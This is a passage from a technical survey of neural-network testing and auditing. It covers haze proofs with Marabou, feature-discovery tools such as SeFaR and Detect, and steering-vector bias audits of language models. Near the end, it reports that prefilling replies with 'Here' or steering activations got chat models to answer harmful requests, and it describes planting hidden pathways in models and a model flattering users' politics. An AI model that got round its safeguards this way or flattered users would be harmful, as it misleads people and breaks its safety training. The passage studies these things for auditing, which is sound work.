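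The networks also ranked differently on haze than on small, unrestricted pixel changes, the kind used in adversarial examples. For one 70 km/h sign, Marabou found errors in one of the small networks after changing each colour value by at most 0.002. The other small network withstood pixel changes roughly three times as large, but it failed at a haze of 0.525, while the first lasted until 0.623. On another sign, the two had the same pixel tolerance, but one withstood twice as much haze. The pixel figures are rough because the search stopped at steps of about 0.002, which is as large as some of the tolerances.

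### Exactly what a haze proof establishes

The first small network classified the image of the 70 km/h sign correctly until the haze reached 0.623. The proof establishes that this network outputs "70 km/h" for that one image under the white-haze formula with any ε from 0 to 0.62. The proof does not cover other images, fog colours or weights, or haze combined with blur.

The formula is a simplification, as Paterson and colleagues say. It spreads haze evenly over the picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. That may matter little when a flat sign fills the picture, since all of the sign is about equally far from the camera. It would matter more for a street scene like the pedestrian classifier's, which has objects at many distances.

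Extending the proof from one image to all similar images is difficult because the haze formula multiplies x by 1 − ε. When x is a fixed number, the result is linear in ε. If x can vary too, the formula multiplies two unknowns, which Marabou's linear constraints cannot express. A developer can prove the property for 10,000 images one at a time, but must then argue statistically from those images to the ones a camera will take.

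A proof also assumes that the verifier is correct and that the network runs as the mathematics describes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* notes that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a network's answer very close to the boundary between two classes can depend on the software that runs it. Verifiers can also have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and two of its benchmarks exist specifically to expose false proofs. These checks matter more as fewer people read a verifier's code. A team at Stony Brook University created the 2026 runner-up, a verifier called vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

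Testing and proof in DeepCert also require different access to the network. Testing is grey-box, since it needs only the network's answers and a formula for haze. The proof uses Marabou, which needs the file with all the weights, so it is white-box analysis directed by knowledge of the context. An outside auditor who can only send images to the network cannot carry out the proof.

### Making other changes provable

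DeepCert's released code prepares only haze for verification with Marabou. The other two changes, contrast and blur, were only tested, because their formulas are not linear in ε. In the contrast formula, ε appears in the denominator.

For contrast, a change of variable solves the problem. Setting c = 1/(1 − ε) turns the fraction (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε) into 0.5 + c(x − 0.5), which is linear in c, and the cut-offs at 0 and 1 behave much like ReLUs. A proof for every c from 1 to 2 would therefore cover every ε from 0 to 0.5.

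In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used a formula of this kind without the cut-offs. They examined an Airbus prototype that labels small grey images as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and an accuracy of 85.3%. They added a layer in front of the network that calculates the altered image from c, so Marabou could treat contrast as an ordinary input. They did the same for brightness changes, which add the same number to every pixel.

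Paterson and colleagues did not report computing time, but the time limits set by Elboher and colleagues give an idea of it. Elboher and colleagues allowed 6.25 hours for each query and 80 hours for each image. They avoided about 60% of the queries by reusing earlier answers, since a proof for a wide range of contrast also covers every narrower range within it.

They found the network much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, and called this somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is so unpredictable. But only the size of the difference is informative, because its direction was certain in advance. Their noise allows every pixel to change independently by up to a set amount, so it includes changes in brightness, which shift every pixel equally. A network can therefore never withstand more noise than brightness change on that scale.

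Blur is harder, because the weights follow a bell curve whose width changes with ε. A method for another curved formula suggests a way to handle it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, wanted proofs about camera movement, which shifts and distorts the image of a flat object such as a road sign. They worked at Joby Aviation, the owner of Xwing's former autonomy division, and at the company Safe Intelligence. Their method has four steps:

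1. Calculate the value of a pixel at several camera angles.
2. Draw straight lines just above and below these values.
3. Work out the fastest rate at which the pixel can change between the sampled angles, and move the lines apart until they must enclose the whole curve.
4. Give the lines for all pixels to a verifier, which checks every image that fits between them.

The same steps could probably handle blur, since a blurred pixel also changes smoothly with ε. However, the lines also enclose some images that no camera movement would produce. A proof is still valid, but failing to find one doesn't mean that the network makes a mistake.

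The results were poor. On 100 handwritten digits, the method certified 76% for sideways camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. On traffic signs, where verification took about 5,300 seconds on average, it certified no images for any of six camera movements, although 178 runs timed out. For a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft on approach constantly moves much more than that. A certificate for 1% of images is of no use to a regulator, but nobody had trained this classifier for robustness, so training may help.

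*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checking driving networks under brightness changes of up to 50% and under vertical motion blur, with each check taking less than a second. It represents these changes with datasets of altered images, so its guarantees depend on how well those datasets capture the changes, whereas a haze proof follows directly from a formula.

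### How large a network verifiers can handle

The benchmarks in the 2026 competition range from networks with about 100 parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The VGG-16 tasks use images of 150,528 numbers, the same size as the pedestrian classifier's, and some of these tasks allow only one pixel to change.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be, because the number of inputs that can vary also matters. One benchmark includes image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A haze query varies only one input, which is an advantage of using context variables over changing pixels freely.

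The type of network also affects how feasible verification is. The benchmark for vision transformers, a newer design that often replaces convolutional networks, uses two networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its designers cut the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The object-detection benchmark likewise replaces most of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network.

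Two benchmarks deal with changes to the whole scene or image. One, from Marabou's developers, adds a second network that slants handwritten digits, so the proof covers every slant that network can generate. The other, MetaRoom, moves a camera around indoor scenes, but only by distances such as 0.00001 m and angles such as 0.00025°, which are too small for any robot to hold a camera within.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 images for each. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds in 5% of cases overall, and in 14% for the worst network. The most accurate of the six labelled 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about as many as DeepCert's best network did in 2021. The verifier could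 certify 60% of the images, but only against changes of at most 2/255 in each colour value, which are too small to see.

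## Finding features that were missing from the tester's list

Someone testing the pedestrian classifier might list light, distance, weather and clothing but not think of crosswalks. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Their software generated the crosswalk hypothesis automatically and then tested it. Several tools now try to extend a tester's list by using AI models to suggest, draw or describe features.

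### Asking a language model where to look

*Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version for models that make predictions from tables of data. The usual tools search such a table for subgroups on which the model does badly. If the model is equally good on 1,000 subgroups, a search with the standard 5% threshold for statistical significance will still flag about 50 of them by chance. A stricter threshold will miss real weaknesses.

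The SMART tool asks GPT-4 for a short list of likely failures, with reasons. It turns each suggestion into a filter on the data and discards those that the data don't support. For one medical model, GPT-4 suggested that failures were likely for elderly patients, patients with several illnesses and patients under conservative management. The data showed accuracy gaps of about 20 percentage points for elderly patients and those under conservative management, but didn't support the suggestion about patients with several illnesses.

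Rauba and colleagues also planted weaknesses in a model to see which methods would find them. When the model had one weak subgroup, SMART found it in every run, while five rival methods missed it in 5% to 75% of runs. When it had three, SMART missed 38% of them and the rivals missed 68% to 92%.

SMART only sorts existing records, so it can't test a condition that is absent from the data. Elderly patients differ from younger ones in more than age, so a gap in accuracy between the two groups doesn't show which difference is responsible. The method also needs columns with meaningful names, which an image doesn't have.

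### A requirement in two parts

SeFaR, a tool for images, can create conditions that the data lack. It starts from an expert's list of features, tests them by editing images, and uses the failures to extend the list. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) tried it on a simulated car, an experimental NASA rover and photographs from Mars.

Each requirement has a precondition, which describes a situation, and a postcondition, which limits the network's output in that situation and serves as the test oracle. In the main driving example, if another vehicle is in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead, the car must not accelerate. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) derives this requirement from a Virginia law against following too closely. The requirement is weaker than the law, which demands a larger gap, so any network that breaks the requirement also breaks the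 law.

Write pre(x) when image x meets the precondition and post(f(x)) when the output of network f meets the postcondition. Let x′ = Δ(x, c) be an edited image in which only feature c has changed. The network is robust if, for every image x and every feature c that is irrelevant to the precondition,

[pre(x) ⇒ post(f(x))] ⇒ [pre(x′) ⇒ post(f(x′))].

The arrow means that if the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one. This is a looser condition than f(x) = f(x′). For example, a car that brakes gently behind a white van and hard behind a red one gives different outputs but still meets the requirement.

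A requirement in if-then form counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part, the precondition, is false. If an edit moves the other vehicle out of the lane, any behavior by the car satisfies the requirement. Such edits waste tests, and a tester who overlooks the change will record false failures. Mozumder and colleagues rely on the expert to leave out any feature that affects the precondition. Under a rule against passing a stopped school bus, for example, the expert must not let the editor turn the bus into a sedan.

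### From a tree of concepts to the next round of tests

The expert arranges the features as trees, with broad concepts at the top and specific ones below. The trees for the driving example include these branches:

- **Vehicle in front:** type, colour, _
- **Type:** truck, bus, sedan, _
- **Colour:** black, green, blue, _
- **Background:** natural, man-made, _

The blank at the end of each line stands for anything the expert left out, and SeFaR tries to fill it.

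1. Choose the features to test, starting at the top of each tree.
2. Take 100 images on which the network meets the requirement, and edit each one ten times per feature. The editor is Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion model, which means that it produces images by gradually turning noise into a picture. ChatGPT writes its instructions, including a list of changes to avoid.
3. Run the network on the 1,000 edited images and keep each one that breaks the postcondition, together with its original.
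4. Show each pair to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Ask whether any of the listed sub-features changed and, where the tree has a blank, what else changed.
5. Group answers with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and add the most common groups to the tree.
6. Go back to the original images and edit only the features found in step 5. Drop features that cause no failures and give low priority to those that cause few.

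The rounds end when the search reaches the bottom of the trees or a limit set by the user.

The car's network estimates acceleration and steering from a windscreen camera in the CARLA driving simulator. The tests are edited versions of 100 starting images, which came from a generator trained to imitate the simulator's pictures. The starting images for Mars were real rover photographs.

### Green vehicles, teal vehicles and a dust storm

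Changing only the colour of the vehicle ahead, or only its type, made the car accelerate in some of the images. The table gives the main failure rates for single and combined changes.

| Requirement | Change | On the expert's list? | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle to green | Yes | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle to blue | Yes | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle to truck | Yes | 10.5% |
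| | Vehicle to green truck | Both parts | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | Lighting | No | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | No | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | No | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | No | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | Yes | 2.4% |

Teal was not in the original tree but emerged from the answers about failing images. Mozumder and colleagues name it, with green and blue, as a colour that led to failures, but they give no failure rate for it. It is also a modest discovery, since teal lies between two colours the expert had already listed. Lighting and the traffic-light pole are better evidence that the method can extend a list. The expert had divided the background only into natural and man-made, and the search added both features and measured their effects.

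The figures only partly support Mozumder and colleagues' conclusion that combined changes make the network more vulnerable. If lighting and poles caused failures independently, 48% of the edits combining the two would cause failures, close to the measured 51.3%. A green truck caused fewer failures than the colour green on its own.

In the Mars case, the network labels the terrain in each photograph. It failed to detect big rocks in 2.4% of the dust-storm images, while strong winds and sun glare caused no failures. The image collection had no dust storms, but the expert had listed them along with the other two kinds of weather. Under SeFaR's rules, the search would have missed the dust-storm failures. When instructed only to change the weather, the editor mostly drew strong winds, and no test failed. SeFaR drops features that cause no failures, so it would have stopped testing weather, but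 the team tested the specific kinds anyway.

An average of 16.3% of tests failed across the study. This average excludes combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures at the top level, including background changes for four of the seven driving requirements, so it overstates how often an arbitrary change causes a failure.

Mozumder and colleagues compare SeFaR with six families of earlier methods in a checklist of capabilities, but they did not run any of them as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the questions and the tree contribute. A tester who repainted the vehicle in twenty common colours would also have found green and blue, and probably teal.

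### When an edit changes too much

Image editors often alter things they should leave alone. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang et al., 2026) shows one that beautified a person and moved an elephant while carrying out other instructions. *Edit-GRPO* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) measures how well editors preserve the parts of an image that should stay the same. The score for FLUX.1 Kontext, a rival of the editor in SeFaR, corresponds to a typical difference of roughly 19 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value.

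The steps above check only the postcondition of an edited image and assume that the precondition still holds. Mozumder and colleagues checked this assumption afterwards, using classifiers trained to recognise each part of the precondition for the car and the NASA rover, and another vision-language model for Mars. On average, 93.4% of the edits preserved the precondition (91.3% for the car, 95.5% for the rover and 99.7% for Mars). The true share may be higher, because the car's classifiers were only 94.5% accurate and so would reject some perfect edits. The team also looked at samples from the worst-scoring group and judged that the precondition still held.

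But this average covers all edits, and only the failed ones matter here. If every driving edit that lost its precondition counted as a failure, then at the average rate those edits would make up 8.7% of the tests. That would explain most of the failures for trucks (a 10.5% failure rate) but only about a fifth of those for green vehicles (39.7%). So the result for green vehicles is fairly safe from this objection, but the result for trucks is not.

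An edit can also preserve the precondition but change more than the intended feature. Replacing a car with a truck, for example, changes the vehicle's size as well as its type, and hides more of the road. The traffic-light pole is a more difficult case because its requirement applies only outside intersections, and traffic lights usually stand at intersections. If the edits added poles, the network may have had some reason to treat the scene as one where turning left is allowed.

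A useful control would be to have the editor reproduce images without changing them, then check whether the network fails on the results. *RBT4DNN* and SeFaR don't include this control, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used a similar one. It had the image model Gemini reproduce ordinary pictures unchanged, so that these and the edited pictures came from the same source. SeFaR's results offer a partial substitute. The team changed the background behind the close vehicle in 1,000 tests, and the car never accelerated, so any other changes the editor made to those images were not enough to cause a failure. Edits to the vehicle could still have side effects that background edits lack, such as making the vehicle look farther away.

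Another option is to repeat the tests with a second editor. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) did this in a different kind of test and found that changing the editor had little effect on the average result. Changing the language model that selected the features and judged the answers had a larger effect.

Another problem is that the study's highest failure rates may include very small steering errors. When the editor could change anything in the background, the car broke the rule against steering left from the leftmost lane in 90.3% of tests. The rule comes from *RBT4DNN*, which checks only which side of zero the steering output falls on. A car driving straight has an output near zero, and this network's typical steering error is about 0.1, so even a slight steer to the left can count as a failure. Mozumder and colleagues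 report how many tests failed but not by how much. A score like the robustness measure in the TaxiNet study would distinguish small errors from large ones.

### When the label is wrong, or right but beside the point

The model that describes the failing images can also make mistakes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports testing a small Qwen model on pairs of images, one normal and one edited to change a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images, but in 131 of those cases it gave the same answer for the edited version, apparently relying on the usual number rather than the image. SeFaR uses a larger Qwen model and shows it both images at once, which should make the task easier. Mozumder and colleagues wrote structured questions to make the answers more reliable, but they report no comparison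 with human descriptions.

Even a correct description may identify a feature that is common among the failures but isn't their main cause. In the driving example, descriptions of blue covered 69% of the image pairs, but green later proved three and a half times as likely to cause a failure. This could happen if the editor produced many more blue vehicles than green ones. Suppose that, when instructed to change the colour, it makes 700 vehicles blue and 100 green. At the measured rates, about 79 blue vehicles and 40 green ones would cause failures, so blue would look like the bigger problem. Counting colours in the images that passed would reveal the imbalance, but the published algorithm examines only the failing ones.

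The next round corrects for this by giving each candidate its own 1,000 edits, so a feature that was merely common should produce few failures. Like the TaxiNet team's test with shadows switched off, this is an experiment on the suspected cause, although an image editor isolates a feature less cleanly than a simulator does. The round would also expose many wrong labels. The failure rates are less precise than they would be with 1,000 different images, because the tests reuse 100 images. For green, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points if all the tests are independent, but about 10 if the ten edits of an image always pass or fail together.

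Later rounds can only test features that earlier rounds found. To be found, a new feature has to appear in an edited image and contribute to a failure, and the vision-language model has to name it. Rare conditions may not appear in the edited images, since image models seem to favour familiar scenes.

### Searching an image generator for influential features

Detect, the method in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), finds what affects the network before naming it. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of adjustable numbers called channels. Changing one channel often changes one recognisable thing, such as the height of the eyebrows in a portrait. The tester therefore needs a generator trained on the right kind of image rather than a list of features.

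For each generated image, Detect estimates how strongly every channel affects the network's score for the correct class. It then changes the most influential channels one at a time and keeps those that lower the score by at least 40%. A vision-language model is given the images from before and after each change, along with a map of their differences, and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a network that detects glasses, removing the glasses is relevant but raising the eyebrows is not. An irrelevant change that lowers the score exposes a spurious feature, which is one the network uses but shouldn't.

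Chen and colleagues compared two networks that detect glasses in portraits with over 99% accuracy. Of the changes that influenced each network, 79% were relevant to glasses in a ResNet-50, but only 33% in a vision transformer called SWAG. The transformer reacted to the width of the face and the brightness of the light, and the ResNet to eyebrows, clothing and the style of the frames. This difference was not visible in their accuracy. But a change can lower a network's score without making its answer wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates and cannot be compared with SeFaR's.

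Detect's search works best with white-box access. Using gradients, it found its candidate channels in about 6 seconds per image, and changing them lowered the score by 0.58 on average. A version that needs only the network's outputs tried all 9,088 channels one by one. It took 140 seconds and lowered the score by only 0.06, so the search would be much less effective for an outside tester without gradients.

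Chen and colleagues checked the labelling more thoroughly than Mozumder and colleagues. They collected 1,069 answers to the same kinds of question from 69 people and chose a vision-language model that agreed well with those answers. It was harder for the models to judge whether a change was relevant than whether the person wore glasses. Some channels also seem to have received both labels in different images, since the relevant and spurious channels for the ResNet add up to 104, but only 94 were studied. If a channel changes the glasses in one portrait and the eyebrows in another, varying it doesn't cleanly test either feature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, and they count a change as relevant if it clearly affects the glasses and only slightly affects anything else.

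They also ran rival methods. Mimicry, which blends whole images rather than adjusting single channels, took 97 seconds to produce a test for the glasses detector, compared with 1.3 seconds for Detect, and altered the image much more. However, Mimicry was better than Detect at finding borderline cases for a car detector. SpRAy, which groups heat maps of the pixels that a network relies on, mostly highlighted the area around the glasses, which didn't show whether the network was using the glasses or something next to them.

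A generator can vary only what it has learned to draw. One trained only on pictures of clear Martian days would have no channel for a dust storm, but SeFaR's editor could add a dust storm because it had learned from a much wider range of pictures.

### How many hidden features such a search finds

We can't tell which features SeFaR and Detect missed, because nobody knows everything the tested networks respond to. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by building 130 detectors, each with a known flaw. One detects birds but gives a lower score unless the background is a beach. Their tool, SAIA, is a language-model agent that proposes a feature, generates and edits images to test it, and writes a conclusion. It then generates new images with and without the feature, and if the detector's scores don't differ as predicted, it starts again.

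With this last check, SAIA's conclusions predicted the detectors' behaviour better than those of similar agents without it. SAIA did less well when the flaw was unexpected, such as an apron detector's preference for aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model's own assumptions limited what it proposed. That is a serious weakness in a tool for finding what people overlook, because those assumptions come largely from text people wrote.

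They also built ten detectors with two flaws each. When a detector needed both features, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped once it had found one good explanation. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A current model would probably suggest better features, but it would still stop too early under the same rule, so a tester would have to make it keep searching after it found one good explanation.

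## Changing an attribute in the input or inside the model

SeFaR and Detect looked for features missing from the tester's list. An auditor checking a bank's language model for gender bias already has gender on the list, but a text can reveal gender in many ways, such as a first name, a job or a turn of phrase, and editing the text changes only a few of them. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead changed the model's internal representation of gender or race and compared the results with those of ordinary prompt tests.

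### Swapping the attribute in the prompt

One of their tests uses 1,000 profiles of German bank customers, each with 20 details such as savings, job and gender. The model reads a profile and rates the customer as a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk. The output is the model's probability for "Bad" divided by its combined probability for "Good" and "Bad". The auditor runs each profile twice, once with the gender given as female and once with it given as male, changing nothing else. This is context variation, although Cyberey and colleagues call it black-box testing.

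The bias score for two groups A and B is

Δ(A, B) = Φ(A) − Φ(B),

where Φ is the average output for a group. Here is an invented example with three customers.

| Predicted chance of bad credit | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender given as female | 20% | 41% | 62% | 41% |
| Gender given as male | 22% | 42% | 62% | 42% |

The score is 41 − 42 = −1 percentage point, so the model rates women as slightly safer. Because the score is an average, a model that favoured women in half the profiles and men in the other half could still score 0.

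### Steering the model

At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word as a vector h of several thousand activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to a concept. The usual way to find one is to subtract the model's average activations on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. The audit uses a refinement of this method that the same researchers introduced a year earlier (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025, *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*).

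1. Show the model sentences that describe people and ask which gender each one indicates. Calculate s = P(female) − P(male) from the probabilities of its answers.
2. Count a sentence as female if s is above 0.05, male if it is below −0.05, and neutral otherwise.
3. Subtract the average activations of the neutral sentences from those of the others. Average the results for the female and male sentences separately, giving more weight to sentences with a more extreme s. Scale both averages to length 1 and subtract the male one from the female one.
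4. Do this at every layer, and keep the vector from the layer where it best separates a second set of sentences.

For the credit test, the auditor sets the gender in each profile to "unknown". While the model runs, a program replaces h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λkv̂.

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far h is from the neutral average in that direction. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal in the profile along this direction. The last term adds back a chosen amount, set by λ, which runs from −1 (male) to 1 (female) in steps of 0.2. The constant k scales these steps to the range of gender signals in the sentences.

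Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (0.3, 2), a neutral average of (0, 0), v̂ = (1, 0) and k = 2. Then ρ is 0.3, and setting λ = 0.5 changes h to (1, 2). The second number, which might carry information about savings, stays the same.

The bias score is now the slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs. The slope would be −5 percentage points if the invented model gave the following averages.

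| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of bad credit | 47% | 44% | 42% | 39% | 37% |

Cyberey and colleagues compare this slope directly with the score from the prompt test, but the two have different units. The slope is the change per unit of λ, and the male and female ends are two units apart, so the model's average prediction differs by 10 points between them. It is also unclear whether those ends match the words "male" and "female" in a loan profile. The scale comes from sentences full of gendered language, and one word in a list of 20 details may produce a much weaker signal. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the data used for scaling may not represent the inputs of a real audit.

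### Where the two methods disagreed

The study used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Three were general-purpose (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), and the others were adapted to law, finance and medicine. The models rated credit, decided whether to convict defendants and whether to admit students to a university, and answered medical exam questions. In the main comparison, most group differences in admissions and medicine were below 1 percentage point. The large disagreements were in the credit and court tasks.

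The table gives the credit scores in percentage points. A negative score means that the model rated women as safer.

| Model | Gender stated | Gender implied by name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 (finance) | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama, steering gave a score seven times as large as the prompt test did. For the finance model, the two methods gave scores with opposite signs. For Qwen, steering showed no more bias than the prompt test. The paper gives two different figures for Qwen's prompt test, apparently because one of its tables has two columns swapped.

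In the court task, the only evidence is something the defendant said. Cyberey and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence in African American Language and a version of it in the English commonly spoken by white Americans. They also tried stating the speaker's race outright and calculated a second steering vector from a different collection of texts. Positive scores mean more convictions for black defendants.

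| Model | Race implied by dialect | Race stated | Steering | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

An auditor of the legal model could report almost no bias, a large bias in favour of black defendants or a large bias against them, depending on how the test varied race. All four models convicted less often when the prompt described the speaker as black, but more often when steering moved them towards the same concept.

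The paper suggests that the two prompt tests conflict because the models often associate a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. That could explain a weak result for dialect, but not the result for a prompt that says "a black man", where the model doesn't have to infer the group. Developers may have trained these models to avoid open discrimination, so that a stated race triggers a correction that a dialect or a steering vector does not, though the study did not test this.

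Cyberey and colleagues also argue that steering is more reliable because different vectors give similar scores. The scores were similar for three models in the court task, but the legal model's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the second vector, which came from a different layer. Two vectors can also give similar scores because they push the model into the same unnatural state.

Steering can also miss effects. In the admissions task, stating an applicant's race as well as giving a name changed Qwen's acceptance rate by 3.18 points, whereas the two steering vectors changed it by 0.88 and 0.14 points. One reason may be that a single direction does not capture everything a model represents about a concept. Cyberey and colleagues (2025) removed the gender direction from several models and measured how strongly their answers still favoured one gender. The measure fell from 0.65 to 0.02 for Mistral-NeMo-12B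 but only to 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. A low steering score therefore does not prove that gender has no effect on a model's answers.

### Looking for an input that gives the same result

If steering reveals a dependence that the prompt test missed, some realistic input should reveal it too. Cyberey and colleagues looked for such an input by replacing the stated gender in the credit profiles with first names. They took the names from US birth registrations, which show what share of babies with each name were girls.

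The third column of the credit table shows the results using only the names at the two extremes. Llama's score of −4.26 is close to the −5.11 from steering, and the finance model's score now has the same sign as its steering score. This is good evidence that the word "female" was a poor test for these two models. A bank that relied on it would have missed a difference that affects real applicants, since they all have names.

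But names convey more than gender. When the team also included names given to one gender only about 90% of the time or more, Llama's score moved from −4.26 to −1.26. A name given to girls 95% of the time is still a girl's name, so gender alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change. Names given only to girls may also differ from the others in popularity or ethnic origin.

The team measured such side effects with Sobol' indices. The index of a variable is the share of the variation in the output that this variable accounts for on its own:

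Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

If changing gender also disturbs how the model uses credit history, the index for credit history should change. Names changed the indices of the main credit variables by up to 0.07, stating the gender changed them by up to 0.02, and steering changed them by no more than 0.01. Steering did not have this advantage in every task. In admissions, it lowered the index of Ministral's most important variable, the applicant's grades, from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59, while names lowered it only to 0.60.

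These indices cannot rule out an artefact. If steering lowered every customer's predicted risk by five points through a pathway that no real profile activates, the variation between customers and every index would stay the same.

No input has yet reproduced the largest result, the legal model's 19.66 in the court task. Dialect gave 2.91 and stated race gave −14.70. Until someone finds realistic evidence about a defendant that has a similar effect, the 19.66 is a reason to investigate the model but doesn't measure how it treats people.

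### States that no prompt produces

A network's later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce from real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of editing activations, including adding average differences, often move them outside the range that natural inputs produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave unused, because the edited model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

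In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt can produce. Prompts are strings of words from a fixed vocabulary, so they can produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space. A point shifted by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another of these points.

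This is only a limited objection to steering audits, because the proof covers only exact matches. Even a shift the size of a rounding error would usually produce a state that no prompt matches exactly, yet it would hardly change the model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. In their experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the prompt nearest to a steered state was usually the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

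They also give an example where the difference matters in practice. Most of the chat models they tested answered harmful requests when made to start their replies with "Here", almost as reliably as when steered. One version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training never answered when made to start this way, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests. An attacker who can only type prompts cannot use steering, so the 91% does not measure the risk from such an attacker.

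Researchers sometimes check for artefacts by measuring how far an edit moved the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction, and that their lengths changed by no more than about 10%. Liu and Chen (2026) argue in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that distance alone is a poor test for artefacts. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some edits activated them. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which edits had worked only because of them.

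Each check's score is how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism edit as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. By these measures, the wrong-mechanism edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A better check restricts later neurons to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

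Such artefacts may be rare in models that nobody has tampered with. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, also one of the audited models, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on a grammar task. But that edit was deliberately prevented from using the direction that carries the real signal, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary steering vectors.

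Cyberey and colleagues did not run a check of this kind. They also report no control with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much any internal change of that size affects a credit rating.

### How much access should an auditor have?

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need this access, along with the weights and information about how developers built the system. Their case is most convincing when an auditor wants evidence that a problem is absent. Queries can't prove this even if none of them produces a bad answer, but examining the internals can sometimes show that the model lacks the mechanism needed to produce one.

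One example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor limited to prompts can only collect examples and look for flattery, but one with access to the activations can train a classifier to tell from them whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do this, the model probably cannot adapt to those views. This result may be uncommon, though, because a capable model is likely to represent what a user has just said. The auditor then has to find out whether the model uses the information, which steering is meant to test.

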